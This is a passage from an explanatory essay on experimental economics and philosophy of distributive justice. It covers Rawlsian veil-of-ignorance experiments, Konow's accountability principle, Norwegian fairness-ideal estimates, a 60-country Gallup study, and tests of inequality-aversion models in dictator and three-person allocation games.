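People's answers changed in 1984 when the goods were for pleasure instead of medicine, and less obvious changes to a question can also affect answers. Hosseini and colleagues cite a study by Uhde and colleagues (2020) in which respondents preferred different principles when they considered scenarios in the abstract than when they had concrete examples. Support for giving goods to those who need them most may therefore depend on whether a survey question states that principle in general terms or describes two people and a pile of firewood.

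Hosseini and colleagues found something similar with their two questions about the pirates' treasure. People seemed more satisfied with their share when they could only accept or reject it than when they could ask to swap it. An offer to swap prompts people to compare their bundle with others, much as the definition of envy-freeness does, so a researcher's choice of question can make envy look more or less important.

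People may also draw distinctions only when a question invites them to. In *Winter is coming*, Bauer, Romann and colleagues (2023) asked participants to rate the importance of four kinds of need and found a clear hierarchy, which the Experimental Philosophy Blog gives as survival, a decent life, belonging to society, and autonomy. But in the firewood study, Bauer and Romann gave each person only one of these kinds and found no significant difference in how people divided the wood. People gave the needier person 58 per cent whether the wood was for heating an art studio or for surviving the winter. Bauer and Romann suspect that their descriptions did not make the kind of need prominent enough. It may also be that people notice how trivial a need is only when they can compare it with a more serious one.

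The 1984 contrast between needs and tastes doesn't depend on respondents comparing the vitamin problem with the taste problem, since nobody saw both.

### Judges with an interest

Real money changes answers most when the person answering could get some of it. In the experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, people seem to have asked to swap bundles mainly for selfish reasons, since they often proposed swaps that would have left the other person worse off. They proposed such swaps less often when they knew how much the others valued the goods.

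Impartial judges have no share of their own to protect, but they can still favour people like themselves. Hufe and Weishaar report that different groups of participants divided earnings in ways that fit a self-serving bias, although none of the money could go to them. Gaertner's students may also have supported education partly because they were benefiting from it at the time.

But self-interest explains only part of what Gaertner found. Students who expected to be in the top half of the income distribution within ten years were more likely than those with modest expectations to defend the workers' rights in every version of the loan problem, although they were less likely to become ordinary workers themselves. Their parents' occupations made no difference. Among men, those with work experience were more likely to keep supporting the disabled person as the number of children grew. Gaertner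 thinks this may reflect the civilian service that many young German men did in place of military service. If so, those men may have supported her because they better understood what the help would mean to her, not to protect their own interests.

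## Which rules do people choose for dividing income?

Yaari and Bar-Hillel deliberately set problems in which Jones and Smith had done nothing to earn the grapefruit. Most people work for their incomes, and what they earn depends on some mixture of effort, talent and luck. A rule for dividing income therefore has to deal with people's claims to have earned their share, which could not arise in the fruit problems. To be the kind of rule Rawls had in mind, it must also suit a whole society.

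Rawls argued for the maximin rule with a thought experiment in which people in an "original position" choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their own class, wealth or abilities, so they can't shape the principles to suit themselves. He predicted that they would unanimously choose maximin. Harsanyi had proposed a very similar thought experiment in the 1950s, but predicted that people would choose the highest average utility. Because these predictions conflicted, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey asked students to make the choice.

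### Five students and four principles

*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) reports on 145 students in groups of five. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes the procedure in more detail and adds many later sessions.

Each student read about four principles. One was maximin, applied to income, and another was maximizing average income, which stands in for Harsanyi's rule. The other two also maximized average income, but with a constraint. The floor constraint kept everyone's income at or above a set amount, and the range constraint limited the gap between the richest and the poorest to a set amount. Students who chose a constraint had to name the amount. Students could also propose their own principles.

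They practised on problems like this one, which shows yearly household incomes in dollars.

| Distribution | Lowest class | Second lowest | Middle | Second highest | Highest class | Average, if the classes are equally large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 13,000 | 24,000 | 27,000 | 32,000 | 21,600 |
| 2 | 13,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 | 28,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 14,000 | 16,000 | 21,000 | 24,000 | 31,000 | 21,200 |
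| 4 | 15,000 | 16,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 | 18,200 |

The booklet left out the averages to make students notice that an average depends on how many people are in each class. If the classes are equal in size, maximizing the average selects distribution 1 and maximin selects distribution 4. A floor of 14,000 dollars selects distribution 3, and a limit of 15,000 dollars on the range selects distribution 2. Moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 gives the lowest class 1,000 dollars more and lowers the average income by 3,000 dollars.

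Students had to pass a test on the principles before going on. Each then chose a principle in four practice problems and drew a slip from a bag. The slip assigned them to an income class, and they earned $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also listed what they would have earned under the other principles. One slip for the lowest class showed $1.30 under maximin, $0.60 under the highest average and $1.20 under an income floor of $12,000.

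Next, the group had to choose one principle together, for higher stakes. The members did not know which income distributions they would be choosing between. If they agreed unanimously in a secret ballot, the experimenters drew a distribution that fitted their principle; otherwise, the experimenters drew one from the whole set. Chance then decided which member got which income. Discussions lasted about 25 minutes on average.

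Across all the sessions, 81 groups settled on a principle. About 78 per cent of them chose the highest average income with a floor. Ten groups chose the highest average income without a limit, and only one chose maximin. Nearly all the rest limited the range of incomes.

Rawls was right that people in such a position can agree. Of the 83 groups required to agree unanimously, 76 did. The other seven were all in Poland, where the organisers had mistakenly stopped the discussion after five minutes.

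Students who argued for a floor said that nobody should starve or go without shelter, and some added that poverty leads to crime. They rejected a higher floor mainly because they thought it would discourage work. A follower of Rawls could answer that maximin already takes this into account, since it would not recommend a floor that discouraged work so much that the poorest ended up worse off.

Most of the groups had no work to do, because their incomes were drawn from a bag. Their arguments about incentives make sense only if they were thinking about real societies. Rawls would have wanted them to do so, because he let the people in the original position know general facts about economics and psychology.

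### Other countries

Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran sessions in Maryland, Florida and Manitoba, and Polish researchers repeated the experiment in Warsaw while Poland was under communist rule. Under the same basic conditions, all 14 North American groups chose a floor, as did nine of the 12 Polish groups that agreed. Of the other three Polish groups, two limited the range and one chose the highest average. The two sets of students differed in age, attitudes to risk and economic ambitions, but none of these differences helped to predict what a group would choose.

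They agreed much less about how high the floor should be. The average floor was between about 10,300 and 11,300 dollars in the three North American locations, just above the 10,000-dollar poverty line that Frohlich and Oppenheimer used for comparison. In Poland it was 19,700.

*Which Is the Fairest One of All?* (Konow 2003), a review of research on justice, reports similar results from Japan and Australia. Results were also similar in a replication that never mentioned justice or fairness, so the students were probably not choosing an income floor just to look fair to the experimenters.

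### Is this the original position?

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls defended maximin as a sensible choice for people who can't estimate their chances, who care little about gains above a secure minimum, and whose other options include outcomes they could not accept. The students were in a different position because they knew that a random draw would place them in one of five classes, so they could treat the classes as equally likely. The worst they could receive was a small payment.

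Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the bad outcomes matter more. In some sessions they lowered the lowest incomes in the practice problems and raised the highest. In others they gave each student a 40-dollar credit and had the group choose a principle for dividing losses from it, because people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Neither change brought maximin much support. But losing part of 40 dollars is very different from living in poverty, so the experiment can't show what people would choose if the choice affected their whole lives.

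The students clearly wanted gains above the minimum, which counts against Rawls's assumption that people care little about them. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, had objected that Rawls's reasons for maximin are really reasons for insurance. An income floor works like house insurance, which people buy because they couldn't afford to lose their houses and stop buying once they have enough cover.

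The support for a high average is also hard to interpret. Someone with an equal chance of every income expects to earn the average, so a purely selfish student would want it to be high. The choice therefore doesn't show that students thought a larger total was more just. In a similar example from Konow, an egalitarian who enjoys gambling might choose equal shares as an impartial judge but very unequal ones behind the veil.

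In *An Experimental Study on Individual Choice, Social Welfare, and Social Preferences*, Traub, Seidl and Schmidt (2008) had 252 students in Hanover rank the same 12 distributions. Some students ranked them as lotteries for themselves, some as planners for a group they belonged to, and some as planners with nothing at stake. Students' attitudes to risk poorly predicted their attitudes to inequality, and planners who belonged to the group were generally more averse to inequality than those who did not. In the 1987 experiment, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey found only one weak link between students' taste for risk and their support for any of the principles. Unexpectedly, the less cautious students were slightly keener on maximin.

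The floor constraint also had an advantage over its rivals: each group could set its own amount, so groups with quite different views could choose the same principle. In the practice problem above, a floor of 15,000 dollars selects the same distribution as maximin, and a floor of 12,000 dollars selects the one with the highest average. In each North American location, at least half of the groups that named a floor set it below 12,000 dollars. A floor that low rules out none of the four distributions in that problem, so it also selects the one with the highest average. These groups' choice was therefore closer to Harsanyi's rule than it appears from the number of groups that chose each principle, with protection against real poverty added.

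Rawls later accepted that a reasonable conception of justice could replace maximin with a guarantee of sufficient means for everyone, though he still thought his own conception the most reasonable. He wrote this in the introduction to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, which the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2014) quotes.

### What people can control

An income floor does not determine who deserves more than the minimum. Konow asked people about cases in which the difference between two incomes had a clear cause. In one, a shop owner moves to a better location and offers two equally hard-working employees a raise from 7 dollars an hour. A coin toss will decide which of them earns 8 dollars and which earns 12. Both accept, but 86 per cent of 142 respondents called the terms unfair. In another case, a supervisor gives a productive employee a large raise and slightly cuts the pay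 of a lazy one, and 80 per cent of 177 respondents called that fair.

The coin toss is a poor test of maximin because the owner could have paid both employees 10 dollars, and Konow admits that respondents may have thought of this. The second case is a better test because the change leaves the worse-off employee poorer. Rawls could still say that his principle applies to institutions, not to a single supervisor's decision.

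Konow explains the difference between the cases with the accountability principle, proposed in *A Positive Theory of Economic Fairness* (Konow 1996). Under this principle, a person's fair share is proportional to the relevant things they can influence, such as effort, and doesn't depend on things they can't, such as a physical handicap. The principle specifies which trait should count, which Homans's formula leaves open.

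In an experiment published in 2000, Konow tested the principle with money. Students prepared letters for mailing, and the experimenter credited each pair with joint earnings, which another student divided for a fixed fee. When every letter earned 50 cents and one student had prepared more of them, the dividers on average gave each student what they had earned. When both had prepared ten letters but had different rates per letter that neither had caused, such as 65 cents and 35 cents, 87 per cent of the dividers split the money equally.

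Accountability is one of three principles in Konow's theory. The others are need, which calls for meeting everyone's basic needs, and what Konow calls efficiency, which favours the largest total payoff. People weigh all three, and the context determines how much each counts. In one American survey that Konow cites, only 6 per cent of 967 people thought it fairer to pay wages according to need than according to how hard people work. The same people might well give need priority when dividing medicine.

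A theory with adjustable weights is hard to refute unless someone can say in advance what the weights will be in a new case. Konow similarly criticises early versions of Homans's approach for being able to explain any result, because people could count any trait they liked. The accountability principle is easier to refute because it predicts that people will not let pure luck affect shares.

### Three ideals and one pot of money

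In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues doubted that everyone follows the accountability principle. They considered three ideals people might hold. A strict egalitarian always wants equal shares. A libertarian thinks each person should keep what they produced. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck, which amounts to Konow's principle.

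The 96 participants were first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each received 300 kroner, about 50 dollars, and a randomly assigned rate of return that either doubled or quadrupled their investment. They could invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each of two games, up to 300 in all, with a different partner in each. In each game, each partner then proposed how to divide everything the two had produced. The experimenters picked one proposal at random and carried it out.

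If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the investments and $a_1$ and $a_2$ the rates of return, the pot is $X = a_1q_1 + a_2q_2$. The fair share for person 1 is

$$\text{strict egalitarian: } \frac{X}{2} \qquad \text{libertarian: } a_1q_1 \qquad \text{liberal egalitarian: } \frac{q_1}{q_1+q_2}\,X.$$

The table works out these shares, in kroner, for four pairs.

| Investments of persons 1 and 2 | Rates of return | Amounts produced | Person 1's share, strict egalitarian | Person 1's share, libertarian | Person 1's share, liberal egalitarian |
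|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 100 | 4 and 4 | 800 and 400 | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| 200 and 200 | 4 and 2 | 800 and 400 | 600 | 800 | 600 |
| 200 and 100 | 4 and 2 | 800 and 200 | 500 | 800 | 667 |
| 200 and 100 | 2 and 4 | 400 and 400 | 400 | 400 | 533 |

The first two pairs produced the same unequal amounts, but the gap comes from a choice in the first pair and from luck in the second. Only the liberal egalitarian treats these two pairs differently. In the third pair, all three ideals disagree. In the fourth, person 1 invested more but had a lower rate of return, so the two people produced equal amounts. Only the liberal egalitarian thinks person 1 should get more than half.

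Participants were dividing money that they could keep, so their proposals mixed fairness with self-interest. They offered their partners 27 per cent of the pot on average, and 31 per cent of the offers were zero. To separate the two motives, Cappelen and colleagues assumed that each participant has one of the three ideals, written $m$, and chooses an amount $y$ to keep that maximises

$$\gamma y - \beta\,\frac{(y-m)^2}{2X}.$$

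The first term is the pleasure of having money and the second is the discomfort of departing from the ideal. The best choice for the participant, unless it exceeds the whole pot, is

$$y^* = m + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}X.$$

People take the amount they think is fair plus a share of the total, and that share is smaller the more they care about fairness.

One proposal is not enough to identify somebody's ideal. In the first pair, an egalitarian who adds a sixth of the pot to their fair share takes 600 plus 200, the same amount as a libertarian who adds nothing. In person 2's place, the egalitarian would still have taken 800, but the libertarian would have taken only 400. Cappelen and colleagues compared proposals across many such situations to estimate how common each ideal was, although they could not say which ideal a particular student held.

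They estimated that 43.5 per cent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 per cent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 per cent libertarians. Leaving any of the three types out of the model made it fit the data much worse. The percentages are rough because there were so few participants, and the share of libertarians could be anywhere from about 5 to 31 per cent.

Students showed little sign of switching between ideals to pick whichever one gave them most in each situation. Switching would have let them justify keeping 59 per cent of the pot on average when the ideals disagreed, compared with 50 per cent when they agreed. They actually kept 73 per cent when the ideals disagreed and 71 per cent when they agreed, a difference that could easily be chance.

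The number of strict egalitarians among the students is surprisingly high. Konow cites two American surveys in which only 3 and 7 per cent of people wanted equal or nearly equal incomes. But the students were dividing a small windfall, and people can share that equally without wanting equal wages.

The investments were also a weak measure of effort. Of the 96 students, 85 invested all 300 kroner, so someone who put 100 into one game had usually put 200 into the other. A student who guessed this could have split the pot equally because both partners had invested the same amount overall. If so, the experiment misclassified some liberal egalitarians as strict egalitarians.

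### Luck and merit in sixty countries

In larger studies since then, participants have had no money of their own at stake. The largest, *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), used the Gallup World Poll to reach more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each participant could redistribute earnings between two workers. The researchers randomly varied whether luck or performance had decided who earned more, and whether redistributing the money had a cost. The study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026.

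Egalitarians equalise earnings whether luck or performance determined them, and libertarians leave them unchanged either way. Meritocrats equalise earnings only if luck determined them. The meritocratic view is close to the accountability principle but not the same, because a worker may perform better through talent, which nobody chooses.

Across the world, the source of the inequality mattered much more to people than the cost of removing it. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden had already found this in Norway and the United States, where the cost had almost no effect on what people chose. This counts against the utilitarian rule, since a costly transfer lowers the total payoff. It also supports the suspicion that the students behind the veil wanted a high average partly out of self-interest.

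Countries differed mainly over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. The meritocratic view was most common in the West, but many countries had substantial numbers of libertarians and egalitarians. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* places Norway and China at opposite ends of the range. According to the press release on AlphaGalileo, people in China and India were especially willing to accept inequality caused by luck, while the meritocratic view was most common in richer, more equal and more individualistic democracies.

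These results are a problem for Konow's claim that people everywhere share the same principles and differ only in how they weigh them. That claim explains some differences between countries. In a 1984 study by Virginia Murphy-Berman and colleagues, Indian students were more inclined than American ones to give a bonus to a needy worker instead of a deserving one, which Konow suggests was because they had seen more serious need. But in the 60-country study, when luck decided who got the extra money, neither worker had earned it, so the accountability principle gives no reason to leave one of them with more. People who did so may have thought that a fair draw entitles the winner to the prize, but respect for a fair procedure is a different principle, which the accountability principle excludes.

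Views of merit also vary with income. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, report that richer people are more meritocratic than poorer people in the same country. Barr, Burns and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in experiments in Oxford and Cape Town, where relatively well-off participants paid more attention to others' starting amounts when these were earned than when they were assigned at random. Relatively poor participants did not. Well-off people may be more meritocratic because hard work has brought them success more often, or because they like to think that it has.

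The views people reveal in these experiments are connected to their politics. In the United States and five European countries, *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* (Harrs and Sterba, 2025) found large differences in support for redistribution between people who had acted as egalitarians, libertarians and meritocrats.

### Many principles, or many kinds of people?

No theory with a single principle describes how people in general divide income. This may be because each person weighs several principles, as Konow thinks, or because each person has a single ideal but those ideals differ, as in Cappelen and colleagues' model. In the second case, a utilitarian or egalitarian theory could still accurately describe some people.

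The experiments on income have not settled whether individuals combine different ideals of fairness. The Norwegian model assumes that each student holds one ideal, so it can't detect a student who combines two. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups combined a decent minimum with a high average, but this might have been a compromise between members who each wanted only one of them.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's records make it unlikely that groups chose a floor as a compromise. Before the discussion began, students privately ranked the principles and said how sure they were, and the researchers turned these answers into scores. Among students whose groups went on to choose a floor, the floor constraint already scored 24.7 on average, compared with 16.3 for maximising average income and 7.9 for maximin. Most of these students seem to have preferred the floor constraint before the discussion.

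## When people divide money, do they favour equal shares or a larger total?

The students who chose an income floor wanted a decent minimum and a high average, but they were also choosing incomes for themselves. Economists have looked for the same mixture of motives in experiments where one person divides a few dollars or marks among two or three people. In most of these experiments nobody has earned the money, so effort and merit are not factors.

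Economists took up the subject partly because people in experiments kept turning down money. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Anyone who cared only about their own money would accept the smallest offer, but responders often reject low ones. In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, decides the split alone and can keep everything. In *Preferences over Income Distributions*, a survey of such experiments, Engelmann and Strobel (2007) report that dictators give away about 20 per cent on average. About a third give nothing and about a fifth give half.

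### Three models of unselfish choices

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike inequality, especially when they are the ones behind. If $x_i$ is person $i$'s payoff and $x_j$ is the other person's, person $i$'s utility is

$$U_i = x_i - a\max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - b\max(x_i - x_j,\, 0).$$

The number $a$ measures how much someone minds having less than the other person, and $b$ how much they mind having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that $b$ is no larger than $a$. They also assumed that $b$ is below 1, because someone with a higher $b$ would throw away their own money to reduce their lead.

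Suppose a responder with $a = 0.5$ is offered 20 dollars out of 100. Accepting would leave them 60 dollars behind the proposer, so their utility would be $20 - 0.5 \times 60 = -10$. Rejecting leaves both people with nothing and gives a utility of zero, so they reject. They would accept an offer of 30 dollars, which has a utility of $30 - 0.5 \times 40 = 10$. The lowest acceptable offer is $100a/(1+2a)$, which is 25 dollars here.

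To match the results of earlier ultimatum games, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 per cent of people have an $a$ of 0, 30 per cent 0.5, 30 per cent 1 and 10 per cent 4. The lowest offers these groups would accept are 0, 25, 33 and 44 dollars respectively.

The formula is less accurate for dictators. Each extra dollar that a dictator keeps raises their payoff by 1 and their lead by 2, so their utility changes by $1 - 2b$. The formula predicts that a dictator will keep everything if $b$ is below 0.5 and give away exactly half if it is above, but nearly half of dictators do neither.

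Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a rival model in 2000, in which people care about their own payoff and their share of the total. For any given payoff, they are happiest with an equal share, and they do not care how the rest is divided among the others. Someone who gets 10 dollars in a group of three would be equally content with (10, 10, 10) and (19, 10, 1), because 10 dollars is a third of the total in both. Under Fehr and Schmidt's model, that person would prefer (10, 10, 10), because (19, 10, 1) puts one person 9 dollars above them and another 9 dollars below.

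In Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's (2002) basic model, people give different weights to their own payoff, the total payoff and the payoff of the worst-off person, but they don't care about inequality itself. If someone gives their own payoff no special weight, the model ranges from the utilitarian rule, where only the total matters, to the maximin rule, where only the worst-off person's payoff matters. People in the model would never make one person poorer unless somebody else gained, though someone who dislikes inequality might.

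One of Charness and Rabin's experiments counts against Bolton and Ockenfels's model. The chooser could give all three people 575, or take 600 and give the others 900 and 300. The chooser's share is a third either way, so the model predicts that everyone will take the extra 25. But 54 per cent chose 575 for everyone. Fehr and Schmidt's model can explain this, because with three people it averages the penalties over the other two. The unequal option is then worth $600 - 150(a+b)$, which is less than 575 if $a + b$ is above one-sixth. Charness and Rabin's model can explain it too, because it gives weight to the worst-off person, who gets 575 instead of 300.

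### Taxing the rich to help the poor

Engelmann and Strobel designed their experiment to distinguish between these models. Between 1998 and 2001, 406 students at the Humboldt University in Berlin each chose one of three distributions of money among three people. In most versions the chooser's own payoff was the same in all three, so a selfish chooser had no reason to prefer any of them. The students chose before they knew which of the three roles they would have, and only the choice of the student given the chooser's role counted.

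In the two problems below, the chooser has a middle income and in effect decides how heavily to tax a richer person to help a poorer one. Thirty students answered each problem.

| Payoffs in marks: richer person, chooser, poorer person | Total | Models and motives that favour it | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helping the poorer person raises the total** | | | |
| 17, 10, 9 | 36 | Fehr–Schmidt, maximin, total payoff | 87% |
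| 18, 10, 5 | 33 | none | 7% |
| 19, 10, 1 | 30 | Bolton–Ockenfels | 7% |
| **Helping the poorer person lowers the total** | | | |
| 21, 12, 3 | 36 | Bolton–Ockenfels, total payoff | 40% |
| 17, 12, 4 | 33 | none | 17% |
| 13, 12, 5 | 30 | Fehr–Schmidt, maximin | 43% |

When helping the poorer person also raised the total, almost everybody helped. When each mark for the poorer person cost the richer one 4 marks, fewer than half chose the most help. Earlier versions with slightly different payoffs, each answered by 68 students, gave almost the same results. Fehr and Schmidt's model can't explain the change, because it predicts the most help in both problems. Bolton and Ockenfels's model does worse. Only two of 30 students made the choice it predicts in the first problem, where no other motive favoured that choice.

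Fehr and Schmidt's model did fairly well here, but it always agreed with the maximin rule. The next three problems separate them.

| Payoffs in marks: person 1, chooser, person 3 | Total | Models and motives that favour it | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The chooser is the richest** | | | |
| 11, 12, 2 | 25 | Fehr–Schmidt, Bolton–Ockenfels, total payoff | 27% |
| 8, 12, 3 | 23 | none | 20% |
| 5, 12, 4 | 21 | maximin | 53% |
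| **The chooser is the poorest** | | | |
| 14, 4, 5 | 23 | total payoff | 60% |
| 11, 4, 6 | 21 | none | 7% |
| 8, 4, 7 | 19 | Fehr–Schmidt, Bolton–Ockenfels | 33% |
| **The others gain or lose together** | | | |
| 16, 8, 5 | 29 | maximin, total payoff | 70% |
| 13, 8, 3 | 24 | Bolton–Ockenfels | 27% |
| 10, 8, 1 | 19 | Fehr–Schmidt | 3% |

The option that only inequality aversion favoured was never the most popular. In the last problem, Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts that students would make both other people poorer to bring the richer one closer to themselves, but only one student did. Herreiner and Puppe's bargainers in Bonn sometimes gave up gains to keep their shares equal, but they were dividing things among themselves.

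Choices changed little when the chooser had to give up a small amount of money. In another version of that problem, the chooser got 7 marks from the first distribution, 8 from the second and 9 from the third. The third now paid the chooser most and was also best by Fehr and Schmidt's measure of inequality. Still, 23 of 30 students chose the first, giving up 2 marks to make the others better off.

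Engelmann and Strobel then pooled the problems to estimate how much each motive influenced choices. An extra mark in the total raised the odds of students choosing a distribution by about 23 per cent, and an extra mark for the worst-off person raised them by about 49 per cent. The measures of inequality had no significant further effect in the direction Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts. When the researchers left the worst-off person's payoff out of the analysis, Fehr and Schmidt's measure seemed very important, which suggests that it had been reflecting concern for the poorest. They concluded that inequality aversion was not a major part of the explanation for the students' choices.

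### Economists and everyone else

The students in Berlin had just started a course in economics or business. In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, a comment published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) argued that this had produced much of the result. They gave other groups two of the problems, the one in which the chooser is the poorest and the one with payoffs of 21, 12 and 3. In the second, they gave the chooser 9 marks instead of 12, so that every model of inequality aversion predicted the choice that helped the poorer person most. The chooser knew their role in advance.

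The table shows what percentage of each group chose the largest total and the most equal distribution. The rest chose the one in between.

| Group | Chooser in the middle: largest total | Chooser in the middle: most equal | Chooser poorest: largest total | Chooser poorest: most equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, economics students (30 per problem) | 40 | 37 | 60 | 33 |
| Munich, economics students (109) | 66 | 23 | 58 | 28 |
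| Munich, other students (83) | 27 | 58 | 25 | 54 |
| Zurich, economics students (58) | 53 | 31 | 53 | 31 |
| Zurich, other students and bank employees (162) | 38 | 48 | 33 | 52 |

Another 36 students in Zurich, none of them economists, answered only the problem with the poorest chooser. Of these, 22 per cent chose the largest total and 56 per cent the most equal distribution. Across all the new groups, economists were about 25 percentage points less likely than others to choose the most equal distribution, after allowing for sex. Women were about 10 points more likely than men to choose it.

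In Zurich, participants on the political right chose equality as often as those on the left. They had placed themselves on a left-right scale, and their placements closely matched their votes. Harrs and Sterba later found that fairness views go with support for redistribution. This doesn't contradict the Zurich result, because they classified people by how they treated inequality from luck and from performance, and the Zurich study did not involve performance.

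Fehr and colleagues thought both that people who care about the total choose economics and that economics teaches people to care about it. Engelmann and Strobel pointed out that their own students were in the second or third week of classes, so they could hardly have learned it there. The students in Munich and Zurich had had more teaching, which might have made them more concerned about the total. The table gives mixed support for that idea. The Munich economics students were much keener on the total than the Berlin ones in one problem, but no keener in the other.

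Part of the difference may also come from who studies economics. Linda Kamas and Anne Preston gave American students ten three-person problems. Among students whose choices consistently fitted one model, women were much more likely than men to be inequality averse (38 per cent of all women, against 10 per cent of men), and men more often fitted Charness and Rabin's model. The economics students were mostly men, which seems to explain most of the difference between them and the other students. It can't explain the gap that Fehr and colleagues found, because they controlled for sex.

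Fehr and colleagues also criticised the statistics. Let $x$ be the chooser's payoff, $D$ the sum of the amounts by which richer people are ahead, and $L$ the sum of the amounts by which poorer people are behind. In any three-person problem,

$$\text{total payoff} = 3x + D - L,$$

so an analysis can't estimate separate effects for all four quantities and has to leave one out. Engelmann and Strobel had left out the chooser's own payoff in their main analysis. The economist Mathias Erlei redid it, leaving out $L$ instead, and the total no longer had a significant effect. The criticism does not extend to the tables of choices, where the students plainly responded to the total. Fehr and colleagues did not report that it changed the result for the worst-off person either.

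In a comment based on three-person groups that chose between distributions by majority vote, Bolton and Ockenfels concluded that people would pay more to reduce inequality than to raise the total. Engelmann and Strobel replied that the comparison was uneven because the voters had much more equality to gain than total payoff. The voters could also choose perfect equality, which the students in Berlin could not. There is some evidence that having this option matters. When Werner Güth and colleagues replaced the equal split in a small ultimatum game with one that was only nearly equal, proposers made more unfair offers and responders rejected fewer of them.

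Bolton and Ockenfels found that people voted for the largest total more often when they voted before learning which position they would hold, perhaps because a fair draw gives everyone the same chance of the best one. The students in Berlin also chose before a draw. When Engelmann and Strobel told 180 other students their roles in advance and let only the 60 choosers decide, support for the largest total fell from 60 to 50 per cent in one problem and from 40 to 33 per cent in another. Neither fall was statistically significant, but both were in the direction Bolton and Ockenfels's finding would suggest.

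### Helping the poor or closing the gap?

Fehr and colleagues regarded the problem in which the chooser is the poorest person as a clean test of inequality aversion. The chooser gets the lowest payoff in every distribution, so the maximin rule gives no reason to prefer one over another. More than half of the non-economists chose the most equal distribution, which looks like strong evidence that they disliked inequality.

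However, the most equal distribution also helps someone, since it takes 6 marks from the person with 14 and gives 2 to the person with 5. Anyone who thinks a mark matters at least three times as much to the poorer of the two would choose it, even without caring about the gap. Engelmann and Strobel suggest extending Charness and Rabin's model so that people give more weight to anyone who is relatively poor, not only the very poorest. Experiments by James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj are consistent with this. In their four-person problems, few people chose the distribution the original model favours if the second-poorest person lost a lot of money as a result.

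A chooser may also want to avoid falling far behind the others, which has little to do with fairness. A chooser with 4 marks is 10 and 1 marks behind the other two under the distribution with the largest total, and 4 and 3 behind under the most equal one.

*Making the World a Better Place* (Güth, Levati and Ploner, 2009) reports an experiment in Jena in which one player received a fixed 6 euros and decided how much a second player would get. In the version with the widest choice, the amount could be anything from 1 to 11 euros, and the second player could not reject it. Giving 11 euros instead of 6 would raise the total without reducing the chooser's own payment, but a chooser who dislikes inequality would still give 6. Of 32 choosers, 15 gave 11 euros, 10 gave 6 and 2 gave 1. Only about 8 per cent of the participants in the whole study were students of economics or business.

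Non-economists do not simply prefer equality to a larger total. Many who will accept a smaller total still object to lowering one person's payoff when nobody gains. About a third of the choosers in Jena kept the other player's payoff down to the level of their own, whereas more than half of the non-economists in Munich and Zurich chose the most equal distribution. One plausible reason is that reducing the total helped a poorer person in Munich and Zurich but helped nobody in Jena. This is only a suggestion, because there were so few choosers in Jena.

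### What later studies add

Fehr and Schmidt's formula can itself describe a concern for the total if $a$ is negative. Rearranging it for two people gives

$$U_i = (1+a)\,x_i - a\,x_j \ \text{ when behind}, \qquad U_i = (1-b)\,x_i + b\,x_j \ \text{ when ahead}.$$

Someone who wants a larger total is glad when the other person gains, whoever is ahead, so their $b$ is positive and their $a$ is negative. Someone who dislikes inequality also has a positive $b$, but resents a richer person's gains, so their $a$ is positive. Giving money away when ahead therefore doesn't distinguish the two motives.

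Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of $a$ and $b$ from 40 articles. The weighted average was 0.47 for $a$ and 0.33 for $b$. A responder with the average $a$ would reject any offer below about 24 dollars out of 100. That supports Fehr and Schmidt, but around 40 per cent of the estimates of $a$ were zero or negative, and the median was only 0.12. People minded being behind more than being ahead in only 57 of 140 pairs of estimates, although Fehr and Schmidt had assumed they always would.

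Estimates of $a$ were higher when people interacted strategically, as in an ultimatum game, than when one person simply decided. This may be why inequality aversion looked so important in the early ultimatum games but not in the Berlin experiment. Responders who reject a low offer may be retaliating against someone who treated them badly, and a formula based only on payoffs can't separate this from a dislike of inequality. Fehr and colleagues suspected that strategic games also make people see each other as opponents. They had economics students play an ultimatum game before the two distribution problems, and support for the largest total fell by 25 percentage points in one and 15 in the other. Martin von der Twer ran the same test in Maastricht in 2005 and found no such effect.

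People also differ more than the average suggests. Of Kamas and Preston's students, 27 per cent made choices consistent with inequality aversion in all ten problems, 25 per cent with Charness and Rabin's model and 14 per cent with selfishness. A third fitted none of these. Fehr and colleagues stress that even a minority of inequality-averse people can matter, because a proposer who might be facing an inequality-averse responder has reason to make a better offer. Fehr and Charness's (2025) survey of the field, *Social Preferences*, concludes that a large majority of people have some concern for others or for fairness.

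The best evidence on the general public is the 60-country study by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, in which people cared much less about the cost of a transfer than about whether luck or performance had caused the inequality. This suggests that the economics students in Berlin were unusual in caring so much about the total. But with only two workers, a more equal division that leaves something for both also helps the worse-off one, so the study can't separate dislike of inequality from concern for the worse off.

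### What payoffs leave out

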